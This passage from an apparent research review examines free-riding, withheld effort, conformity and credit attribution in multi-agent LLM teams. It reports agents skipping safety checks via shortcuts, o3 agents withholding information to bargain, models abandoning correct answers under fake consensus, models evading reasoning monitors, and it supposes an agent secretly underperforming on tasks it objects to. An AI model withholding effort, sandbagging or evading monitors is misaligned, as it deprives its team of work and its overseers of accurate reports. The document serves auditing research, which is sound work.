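Agents that guessed could get the same final score as agents that checked. GEPA produced three sets of instructions for Claude Opus 4.8, and all three reached 100% in the standard game. The set that made agents check every time still scored 100% when the game changed. The other two relied on the shortcut and fell to 12.5% and then zero. A developer can find such shortcuts by varying features of the task that should not matter and seeing whether the team still succeeds.

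### Rewarding effort that changes the result

Teaching a model to make an effort doesn't guarantee that its team benefits. When Malenfant trained small models on scripted examples of the whole procedure, SmolLM3-3B learned it well, and team success rose from 0.9% to 64.7%. Qwen3-0.6B learned mainly to check, and its rate of checking rose from 0.4% to 74.5%. But its teams succeeded only 0.7% of the time because the information seldom reached the teammate and affected its choice.

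Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, rewards a check for the difference it makes. It has two main parts:

- *Matched cases.* The method creates four versions of each case that look identical to the agents. In each agent's list, either of the two most valuable options may be the unsafe one, so no fixed rule gives the right answer in all four.
- *Replay.* The method runs each version with the check and again without it, and compares the rewards, including the query cost and the local reward that the agent gives up.

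Suppose the teammate also pays. If a warning corrects the teammate's choice, the check raises the team's total by 0.70, from 0.40 to 1.10. If the teammate would have chosen correctly anyway, the check lowers the total by 0.45, from 1.55 to 1.10. CREDIT counts the worst result across the four versions and gives no credit if it is negative. Before this final stage, three others train the agents separately to check, pass on what they learn and use a warning.

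The table shows results for five models in the standard game, a game where value does not predict danger ("unrelated") and one where the least valuable option is unsafe ("reversed"). A check is useful if it raised the reward above that of the best replay without it. The table gives useful checks as a share of all opportunities to check.

| Model | Agents that checked | Team success: standard / unrelated / reversed | Useful checks: standard / unrelated / reversed |
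|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 41 / 33 / 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 25 / 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 29 / 53 / 66% | 50 / 23 / 13% |
| OLMo-7B | 99% | 42 / 54 / 52% | 56 / 26 / 10% |
| Gemma 4B | 92% | 26 / 41 / 48% | 39 / 26 / 20% |

With CREDIT, the agents kept checking, and Muse and Opus no longer failed when the game changed. It is less clear that the replay was responsible. An unwarned agent that always takes its most valuable option is right in two of the four versions, which is enough to reduce the worst-case credit to zero. In the final stage, Opus earned no credit on any of its 32 validation cases in any of three runs, and Muse earned some on between one and six. Only the first stage, which selects instructions that make agents check, had changed anything for either model. Their perfect scores are therefore good evidence for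 directly training agents to check, but much weaker evidence for the final credit formula.

Training for a particular cooperative behaviour can also reduce team success. In a trust game, CREDIT raised OLMo-7B's rate of the intended behaviour from 42.2% to 92.7%, but team success fell from 78.4% to 39.1%.

### Idleness without a payoff

The solver that produces blanks doesn't fit the definition of free-riding, because leaving a blank saves it nothing and gives it no private advantage. ReMA credits both agents with the team's success and penalizes neither for using tokens, and the same weights play both roles. Even if training counts as a payoff because it strengthens whatever it rewards, the blank earns the solver no reward at its teammate's expense. The solver already receives full credit for the result, so a larger share of the reward can't help. The developer has to change how the training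 assigns credit.

Wan and colleagues describe a case closer to free-riding. A planner with 1 billion parameters could break a problem down, rewrite it or pass it on unchanged, and had to write its choice in a strict format. It soon learned to pass every problem on unchanged, which avoided penalties for bad formatting. This benefited the planner, but a model that small may have been unable to do the job.

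The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats free-riding and lazy agents as one failure, in which an agent contributes almost nothing and receives equal credit. This is reasonable for only spotting the problem, since the two look alike in a log.

How much an idle agent hurts a team depends on whether the task needed it. In Zhang and colleagues' main results, a single 7-billion-parameter agent trained alone averaged 55.1% across seven tests, compared with 52.0% for the ReMA team and 58.4% for the team with all three changes. A developer with a lazy ReMA team would have done better to remove the second agent than to leave it idle. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) found that trained teams clearly beat a single agent on work that divides well, such as gathering resources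 or building a bridge in a simulated world, so an idle agent wastes much more there.

Skipping needless work is not a fault in itself. While the shortcut worked, Muse's agents lost nothing by skipping checks, and the team earned more. Opus had the opposite problem after CREDIT training. In the reversed game, it paid for every check, but none raised the reward.

The agents had no way of noticing when the shortcut stopped working. This hardly matters under the game's scoring. The shortcut earns each agent 1.00 when it works and 0.35 when it fails for both, while checking always earns 0.55, so the shortcut earns more on average unless it fails more than 69% of the time. But the scoring treats an unsafe choice as no worse than a missed reward. If each failure also subtracted 10 units from an agent's reward for damage, checking would be better once the shortcut failed more than about 4% of the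 time. A developer who wants agents to keep checking should include a realistic penalty for failure in the training reward, and should have them check a random sample of cases even when a shortcut seems reliable.

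## Telling unwillingness from inability and from conformity

When a team underperforms, an agent may be unwilling to help, unable to help, or only repeating what its teammates have said. The remedies differ. A larger reward does nothing for an agent that can't format a message, and clearer instructions may do little for one that is withholding help to get something in return. An auditor can rarely identify the cause from logs alone, and usually has to change one part of the team at a time and see whether the result changes.

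### A team in which sharing is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a team in which no agent has a direct reason to refuse help. Ten copies of one model play employees of a company for twenty rounds. Together they hold 100 items of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four items drawn at random, so it almost always has to ask teammates for some of them. A public directory lists who holds what. Messages are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends an item keeps a copy. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the prompt tells every agent to maximise the whole team's revenue and to cooperate.

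An agent's best plan is simply to ask for everything it lacks, send whatever its teammates ask for, and submit a task once it has all four items. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in twenty rounds. A script that followed this plan averaged 204, which the researchers treat as the optimum.

An agent that refuses a request in this setting withholds effort but saves nothing. Under the definition used so far, the refusal is free-riding only if the agent hopes to gain an advantage, for instance by trading the item for one it needs.

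### Automating the requests, then the replies

A team can complete fewer than 204 tasks because its agents do not send items, or because they do not request them or submit finished work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one side of the exchange at a time.

- *Automated requests.* In every round, the software asks the listed holders for each item that an agent lacks. The agents decide whether to send it. A team of willing agents should come close to the optimum.
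- *Automated replies.* The software truthfully answers every request that an agent makes. The agents have to ask for the right items and submit their finished tasks. A team of able agents should come close to the optimum.

The table gives the tasks each team finished as a percentage of the optimum.

| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
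| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The o3 agents could ask for items and submit tasks, since they came close to the optimum when software did the sending. When requests were automated instead and the agents had to send the items themselves, the team did no better than it had without any automation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99.1% with automated requests, so it sent what its teammates needed and lost output mainly by asking for too little. Teams of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were similarly weak before anything was automated, but for different reasons. GPT-5-mini did well when it only had to ask, which suggests that its weakness was in sending.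 Flash did well when it only had to answer requests, which suggests that it had trouble asking.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini were unwilling to share, but this is doubtful for o3-mini. When requests were not automated, o3-mini answered 94.6% of them and its team finished half of the possible tasks, but the team's output fell by two thirds when software generated the requests. An agent that objects to sharing should object whether or not requests are automated. The software generated about seven requests per agent per round at the start, and o3-mini may have coped badly with so many at once.

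The ability test wouldn't have revealed this, because software did all the sending. It shows that an agent can ask and submit, but not that it can answer a batch of requests in the required format. An auditor can test this by ordering the agent to send one named item and checking whether it arrives.

Counting unanswered requests cannot replace these tests. GPT-5-mini's recorded response rate was only 74.0% even when software answered every request, perhaps because the environment ignores duplicate transfers.

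Unwillingness does not fully explain o3's behavior either. Without automation, its agents submitted only 44.6% of the tasks for which they had all four items, although submitting was the only way to earn money. A purely selfish agent would have submitted every one, as o3 did with automated replies. Its teams also exchanged 29 messages per finished task, compared with 3.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the negotiations may have distracted the agents from their own work.

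### Reading the agents' stated reasons

In every round, each agent also had to explain its strategy in a note that its teammates could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these "private thoughts" for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. They found them in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, even though its teams finished only about 27 tasks per run in this analysis. This low rate is a further reason to doubt that o3-mini was holding back on purpose.

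One o3 agent wrote that an item with a value of 100 "will be a great bargaining chip". The number was only the item's content, like a sales figure in a report, and did not affect what anyone earned. The agent may have mistaken it for a price. Yadav and colleagues interpret the bargaining as a deliberate choice rather than a misunderstanding, but an agent can deliberately choose to bargain because it has misunderstood the rules.

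The word search is crude because it counts "leverage" even when an agent only means "use". Each prompt also included the agent's earlier notes, so one remark about bargaining in the second round could lead to many more. The notes may also be wrong, as any model's account of itself may be. The case against o3 is persuasive because the notes agree with the automation test. The evidence from changes to the rules is more mixed. A small bonus for each item sent nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect from an able but unwilling agent. However, spelling out the best plan also raised its output by 83%.

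Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though the evidence came mostly from tests that told the model to do so.

### Newer models and divided puzzles

All eight models in the sharing experiment date from 2025, so the percentages can't be applied to current models. An auditor would have to repeat both tests on the models in the team being audited.

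*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a different test on eleven models, including some later ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It used 32 puzzles that a single agent can usually solve. One agent first received the whole puzzle. Then two copies of the same model each received half of the information and had to work out the answer by exchanging messages. If the pair fails a puzzle that the single agent solved, the model does not lack the reasoning skill. The agents also have little reason to hold back, because they produce one joint answer.

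The weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone, and this loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. In the failed conversations, agents tended to state facts that appeared in neither half of the information, fail to ask for what they lacked, fail to combine the two halves, or accept a partner's answer without recomputing it. A judge model identified these faults in the transcripts, which shows only that they accompany failure. But a prompt that addressed all four recovered a substantial part of the loss, so at least some of them probably cause failure.

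When an agent in these puzzles never mentions a crucial fact, it is more likely to have overlooked its partner's need for the fact than to be withholding it, although the two can look the same. Automating the requests is a useful test because a direct question distinguishes the two cases.

By contrast, general capability was almost unrelated to the team's output among Yadav and colleagues' eight models, with a correlation of 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but the contrast makes sense if more capable models coordinate better but aren't necessarily more willing to share.

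### Agents that give up a correct answer

Conformity can make a capable agent fail even when no agent is withholding anything. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li asked three models to find an identification number by linking three facts scattered through a system log. Every prompt also contained a wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess.

Some prompts included a statement that one or more named AI models would audit the answer. Prompts with a single auditor included no opinion about the number, while those with two, three or five included a claim that all the auditors had already agreed on the wrong number. The auditors did not exist, so they could not persuade the model with arguments. The table shows how often each model answered correctly when the log was placed among text from software bug reports.

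| Model | No auditors | One auditor, no opinion | Two agree on the wrong number | Five agree on the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three models could solve the problem, and all saw the wrong number from the start. The claim that others had agreed on that number lowered the scores. In one of the two other settings, which used conversations as background text, GPT-5.4's score also fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt merely mentioned an auditor. The auditors did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6 in any setting.

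Shehata and Li say that GPT-5.4's independence collapses once there are two auditors. Their design can't establish this, because going from one auditor to two also introduced the false agreement, and they didn't test a single auditor who endorsed the wrong number. Adding more auditors who agreed did not make GPT-5.4 much worse, and in two of the three settings it recovered slightly.

GPT-5.4 seems to have dropped some correct answers after finding the evidence for them. A judge model rated how many of the three linking facts GPT-5.4 cited in its written reasoning, on a scale where 1 meant none and 5 meant all three. With two auditors, the average rating was 3.4, but GPT-5.4 answered correctly only 23% of the time and adopted the auditors' number 74% of the time. We can't tell from these figures how many correct answers it derived and then dropped, because they are averages over many trials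 and a model can cite the facts without drawing the right conclusion.

Sparse reasoning is harder to interpret. In another setting, GPT-5.4 got every answer right without auditors while citing almost none of the facts, so its brief explanations evidently did not mean it had skipped the work. Before inferring anything from missing reasoning, an auditor needs to know how much the model normally writes on that kind of task.

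None of Shehata and Li's six measures counts tokens or any other burden on the individual model, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were saving effort. A model that works out the right number and then reports a different one has saved very little effort.

### How many independent opinions a team holds

Conformity is harder to recognise when nobody has planted a wrong answer, because agents can also agree for good reasons. Bertalanič and Fortuna borrow a formula from survey statistics that converts *N* agents with correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

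independent opinions = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' answers. If it is 0, all *N* opinions are independent, and if it is 1, the whole team counts as one agent. At a correlation of 0.85, thirty agents count as about 1.2 independent agents (30 ÷ 25.65). Adding more would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.85, which is also about 1.2.

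Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated a correlation of 0.85 for debates on hard multiple-choice questions between copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. But copies of one model may agree before they exchange any messages. The next table applies the formula to teams of thirty, using the correlations the researchers fitted for each condition.

| Questions | Before any discussion | After debate | After each agent reconsidered alone |
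|---|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple choice | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Hard arithmetic, free-form answers | 4.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

On both sets of multiple-choice questions, the thirty agents were equivalent to about one independent agent from the beginning. Debate can't have caused that, so the figure of 1.2 is evidence of redundancy rather than conformity. Only the arithmetic problems show agents converging because they read one another's answers.

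A control experiment supports this reading of the arithmetic result. Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the teammates' answers with answers to unrelated questions of similar length. The team then counted as about 6.3 independent agents, so the loss came from what the teammates wrote about the problem, not from the longer prompt.

Convergence isn't always harmful. In the arithmetic debates, agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, and debating teams' accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of agents who reconsidered alone. A team also counts as one opinion when all its members know the answer. But a user may mistake thirty matching votes for thirty separate confirmations. Even mixing three model families raised the count of independent opinions on the hard multiple-choice questions only from 1.2 to about 1.8.

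### When a larger team fails more often

A team can succeed less often as it grows even if its members behave almost exactly as before. If the team succeeds only when all *n* members are right, and each is independently right with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. In Yadav and colleagues' environment, a task needs four items. If teammates answered each request 90% of the time, only 66% of tasks that needed all four items from others would get them at the first attempt.

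Malenfant measured this effect in the game where agents can pay to discover a hidden danger. In larger teams, the agents form a ring in which each can check the next agent's case, and the team succeeds only if every agent makes the right choice. Each query cost 0.10. The table compares teams of two and ten, with 45 episodes at each size.

| Model | Agents that checked, 2 → 10 | Agents that earned the local reward, 2 → 10 | Team success, 2 → 10 |
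|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 96.0% | 0% → 4.0% | 100% → 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% → 14.7% | 10.0% → 85.3% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 47.8% → 17.6% | 0% → 0% | 17.8% → 0% |

In the team of ten, each GPT-5.6 Sol agent made the right choice 96% of the time and skipped the check in favour of the local reward the other 4%. The game's all-or-nothing rule magnified the effect of those skipped checks. Ten such agents should all be right in about 66% of episodes (0.96¹⁰), and the team succeeded in 68.9%. Someone who saw only the team's results might wrongly conclude that many agents had stopped contributing.

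Compounding doesn't explain why Opus's teams of ten never succeeded. Its agents chose correctly 88.9% of the time in teams of two, and at that rate a team of ten would have succeeded in about 31% of episodes. All of Opus's commands were valid, and most of its agents took the local reward instead of checking, so their effort fell.

As calculated earlier, an agent in a team of ten gains from checking only if each of its nine teammates checks at least about 99% of the time. The team as a whole still gains if they check 90% of the time, because the agent's check then adds about 1.94 to the ten agents' total reward and subtracts only 0.45. An agent that cared about the total should therefore still check. Opus's behaviour fits self-interest combined with doubts about its teammates, though Malenfant did not test what Opus expected them to do.

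GPT-5.6 Sol's agents kept checking even where, by this calculation, holding back was the selfish choice. They checked 96% of the time, below the 99% needed for checking to be in an agent's own interest. This is better evidence of willingness than the model's perfect score in the pair, where checking was also the selfish choice.

Muse, by contrast, has trouble following the response format. Its agents also checked less often in the larger team, but they never earned the local reward instead, and the share of valid responses fell from 44.4% to 12.7%. They may also have become less willing to check, but we can't judge that until Muse can follow the format.

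Comparing teams on different measures can also exaggerate the effect of team size. Yadav and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% when they doubled the team from ten agents to twenty. The figure for ten agents is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, but the figure for twenty matches the number of finished tasks divided by 400, roughly the most the team could finish. The ten-agent team scored 80.5% on this second measure, so the decline was only about 7 points. On the same measure, o3 rose from 17.2% to 18.4%.

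### Withheld effort without self-interest

An able agent may also hold back because it objects to the work. A model with ethical doubts about a task might submit a poor attempt instead of refusing openly, and the result would look like inability.

An auditor can test whether an agent lacks skill or objects to a task's purpose by giving it the same tasks with different stated purposes. A lack of skill should lower its results about equally whatever the stated purpose, whereas an objection should lower them only under the purpose the agent objects to.

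An agent that holds back because of an ethical objection is withholding effort, but this doesn't meet the definition of free-riding, because the agent isn't trying to save itself work or gain a private advantage. A larger share of the reward would be a poor remedy for such an objection. It might be better to let the agent decline openly so that someone else can take over the task.

### From symptom to likely cause

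The easiest test is to compare the team's success rate with the product of its members' individual success rates. This comparison needs no new runs if the logs record individual results. It then makes sense to test ability before willingness, because an agent that cannot do a job will fail whatever the reward. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange for all ten agents at once, which works when they all run on the same model. In a mixed team, an auditor should automate it for one agent at a time and leave the others unchanged.

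An agent can have more than one fault, so a positive result on one test is no reason to skip the others.

| Symptom | Test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The team fails more often as it grows | Multiply the members' individual success rates | Compounded error if the product matches the team's success; a change in individual behaviour if those rates fell sharply as the team grew |
| An agent finishes little of its work | Give it all the information it needs and let it work alone | Inability if it still fails; poor coordination or unwillingness if it succeeds |
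| An agent does not volunteer information | Ask it directly for one named item | Failure to notice the need if it sends the item; unwillingness if it refuses or bargains; inability if it tries and gets the format wrong |
| An agent ignores many requests | Order it to answer a similar batch, then make sharing pay | Inability if it can't answer the batch on orders; unwillingness if it can, but does so unprompted only when sharing pays |
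| An agent skips a costly check | Lower the cost while keeping the check equally difficult | Self-interest if it checks more often; inability if it still produces invalid commands |
| An agent always agrees with its teammates | Record its answer before it sees theirs | Shared knowledge or a shared error if the answer was already the same; conformity if it changed to match |
| An agent does poor work on one subject | Give it the same task with a different stated purpose | An objection to the purpose if its work improves; inability if it does not |

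## Measuring how much each agent contributed

An agent's contribution is the difference its work makes to the team's result. Logs record how many messages an agent sent and how many tokens it used, but these counts don't measure its contribution.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a team in which counting tokens or messages would give badly wrong results. (This is a different group from the one that tested planners and executors.) Agent A supplies a background fact and agent B finds the key evidence. C rewrites the evidence, D combines it with A's fact in a longer summary, and E writes the final answer directly from what B found. D may write the most, but the answer would be the same without A, C or D. Counting tokens could rank D first, and counting messages would rank all five equally.

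Self-reports are no better, because a self-interested agent can exaggerate and an honest one often doesn't know what happened to its work. D, for example, cannot see whether E read the summary. Ratings by teammates have a similar weakness. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, point out that malicious agents can manipulate an earlier method in which agents rated themselves and each other.

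### Leave-one-out

A more direct approach is to run the team with and without the agent. If *v*(S) is the share of tasks that a group of agents S solves, then

leave-one-out contribution of agent *i* = *v*(whole team) − *v*(team without *i*).

*Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured each agent's contribution in debates between two GPT-3.5 agents and a weaker Baichuan2-7B agent, both models from 2023. On 200 school mathematics problems, the full team scored 76.1%. It scored 75.7% without one of the GPT-3.5 agents and 81.5% without the Baichuan2-7B agent, so the GPT-3.5 agent contributed 0.4 percentage points and the Baichuan2-7B agent −5.4.

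The strong agent's figure is probably so low because the other GPT-3.5 agent could do the same work. Leave-one-out gives little credit to agents that can replace each other. Suppose agents A and B solve the same 80% of tasks, whether alone or together, and agent C adds nothing to any group. Removing any one of them leaves the team at 80%, so all three get a contribution of zero. An auditor who removed both A and B because of these scores would leave a team that solves no tasks.

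When agents need each other, leave-one-out gives too much credit. In an example from *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, so that another can escape and collect 10. If neither can earn anything alone, removing either one eliminates the whole net gain of 9, so each gets credit for 9 although there is only 9 to share.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953. It treats the agents as joining the team one at a time and credits each with whatever it adds when it arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. Agents A, B and C can arrive in six orders.

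| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A and B get 0.4 each and C gets zero. The values always add up to the whole team's result minus an empty team's result, which is 0.8 here. In the escape room, each agent gets 4.5.

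The same average can be written without listing the orders:

Shapley value of *i* = sum of weight(S) × [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)] over every group S that lacks *i*,

weight(S) = *s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!

Here *n* is the size of the team, *s* is the size of the group, and *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. For agent A, the empty group has weight 1/3 and the group containing only C has weight 1/6. A adds 0.8 to each of these groups and nothing to a group that contains B, so A's value is (1/3 + 1/6) × 0.8 = 0.4.

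Anyone who reuses published code or formulas should check that they compute Shapley values. Hua and colleagues use Shapley values to set payments between agents, but their formula for use after a task replaces the agent's contribution to each group with its contribution to the full team. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula gives the leave-one-out figure, and A and B would get nothing.

Leave-one-out is still the right measure for deciding whether to drop one agent and keep the others, but the Shapley value is better for dividing credit. An agent's Shapley value can be negative, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses negative values to penalise agents that lower the team's result.

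### The cost of running every group

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the result of every possible group of agents. That means 7 groups for three agents, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Each group also has to attempt enough tasks to give a reliable success rate.

A team's structure can reduce the number of groups that need to be tested. *HiveMind* (2025) computes Shapley values for a team of seven agents arranged in layers of three, three and one. It gives a score of zero, without a run, to any group that cannot produce output, which leaves 49 groups to test.

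For larger teams, the usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of arrival orders. In the three-agent example, 100 random orders would estimate A's value to within about 0.08. Each order takes up to one run per agent, so 100 orders for a team of ten would take up to 1,000 runs, almost as many as the exact calculation. A team of twenty would need at most 2,000 runs instead of a million.

### Re-running agents whose outputs vary

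All of these methods compare separate runs, and language models rarely produce the same run twice. Suppose a team solves a task 80% of the time whether or not a particular agent takes part. If an auditor runs the team once with the agent and once without it, the results will differ 32% of the time. In half of those cases the agent will seem to have helped, and in the other half it will seem to have done harm.

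Removing an agent also changes every later message that would have responded to it. An auditor can limit this variation by saving a run partway through and continuing from there, but the restored run may not match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed script in place of a language model and tools that failed at random. Restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The runs differed because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Restored copies all matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The final grades were the same in every case, but an auditor should still restore a run without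 changing anything and compare it with the original before crediting any difference to an agent.

Cui and colleagues tried to avoid repeating the debate by asking the remaining agents, after it ended, to disregard one agent's answers and answer again. In the mathematics debates described above, the team scored 81.1% whether it ignored a strong agent or the weak one, so by this measure each had lowered the score by 5 points. But the agents had already revised their answers after reading their teammates', which an instruction can't undo, and the extra round may have improved their answers by itself.

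Jiang and colleagues' method, SLIC, needs only one run. A language model traces each part of the final answer back to the agents that supplied it and computes Shapley values from these links. They compared SLIC with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. In the table, a ranking agreement of 1 means a method ranked the three agents in the same order as the exact Shapley values, and the error is the total difference from those values in points of credit.

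| Method | Relative cost | Ranking agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 7 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0.58 | 15.1 |
| A model judging the whole run | 1 | 0.48 | 12.9 |
| SLIC | 1 | 0.81 | 6.6 |

The test was easy for SLIC because the three agents worked independently. The researchers also excluded grading criteria that the grading model judged inconsistently when it repeated the assessment. In a sample of 15 questions, 22% of the criteria were judged inconsistently for at least one group of agents. SLIC also has trouble dividing credit between redundant agents. In one case, two agents recognised a parasitic skin disease, but SLIC gave one of them all 7 points instead of giving each 3.5.

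### Credibility scoring

Ebrahimi and colleagues use contributions to decide how far to trust each agent in future. Their system, published in May 2025, works as follows:

1. Every agent starts with the same credibility score, such as 0.5.
2. The agents answer a question, in some versions after exchanging messages.
3. The system combines their answers. One version converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists with the credibility scores as weights, and picks the answer closest to the average. In another version, a coordinating model reads the answers and the scores and writes the final answer.
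4. A judge model gives the final answer a reward between −1 and 1.
5. The system estimates each agent's contribution. If the agents did not communicate, it computes Shapley values by recombining the answers they have already given, so no agent has to run again. Otherwise, the judge reads the conversation and divides the contribution among them. The agents never see these figures, which makes them harder to game.
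6. The system updates each score and uses it for the next question:

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward).

With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.50 and a contribution of 0.4 would rise to 0.52 after a reward of 1 and fall to 0.48 after a reward of −1.

Under this formula, the score of an agent that contributes nothing never changes. The worked examples in the paper seem to follow a different rule, which first subtracts an equal share (0.2 in a team of five) from the contribution. In one example, the team answered wrongly, and the scores of two honest agents with a contribution of zero rose by about 2%. The increase makes sense for an honest agent whose teammates overruled it, but an idle agent would get the same increase.

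An idle agent could therefore gain credibility in any team that fails more than about half the time. One of the tested teams answered 35.5% of its questions correctly. If every reward there had been 1 or −1, the credibility of an agent that always contributed zero would have risen from 0.50 to about 0.88 in 100 questions. The system targets saboteurs, and it would need a separate check for free-riders.

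Most tests used teams of two honest agents and three that the researchers told to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on small models (3 to 7 billion parameters), and GPT-4o mini was the judge. Giving the coordinator the credibility scores usually raised accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points. For example, Qwen2.5 agents went from 65% to 75.5% on school mathematics problems. When the agents did not communicate, the gains were only about 2 to 6 points. Majority voting did better than credibility scoring on the school mathematics problems, apparently because the judge made mistakes when dividing credit.

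The system depends heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 cut the Qwen team's mathematics accuracy by 54%. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work. The team solved 12% to 16% of these problems, whereas a single agent had solved 32% before any discussion. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

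### Finding the agent behind a failure

Most work in 2026 on attributing results to single agents concerns failures. A model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 220 failed runs, and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) used 1,228. In *BLADE*, a model first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks only the most likely of these handoffs to see whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it.

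| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Guo and colleagues, average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, Magentic-One teams, natural failures | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Magentic-One teams, planted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% |

An auditor who acted on a single verdict would blame the wrong agent about a third of the time. The last two rows, from the same framework, suggest that natural failures are much harder to diagnose than planted ones. Chen and colleagues' figures are also for a judge that has the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with full logs fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

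Some high scores for locating errors in agent logs are misleading because the logs contain clues to where the error is. *Who&When Pro* is a set of 12,326 failed runs with planted errors. Guo and colleagues found that the logs of 636 of its 811 Magentic-One runs revealed the step with the error, and they removed the clue before testing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes small models that scored at least 99.7% on another benchmark by learning where the reasoning in its logs stopped. Adding more reasoning after that point lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points.

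There may also be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined failed runs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. The answer can also depend on the rule for assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Guo and colleagues blame the invention, because it is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. This second rule is better for finding skipped checks, although it can't show whether the checker was lazy or tried and missed the error.

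A practical alternative is to correct the suspected step and rerun the steps after it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether this correction fixes the run, although correcting a step can fix the run even if the problem began elsewhere.

These tests include only failed runs, so they miss a free-rider whose teammates complete the task without its help.

### What a contribution of zero means

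A score of zero doesn't prove free-riding. The agent may be redundant, which is why A and B get zero under leave-one-out. It may lack the ability to help, its teammates may have ignored its good work, or the task may have been so easy that the team didn't need its help. Agent C gets zero under both measures, but if it tried as hard as it could, it is not a free-rider.

A positive contribution doesn't clear an agent either, because free-riding means contributing less than one could. The relevant comparison is between the agent as it behaves now and the same agent making a full effort:

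shortfall = *v*(team with the agent at full effort) − *v*(team with the agent as it is).

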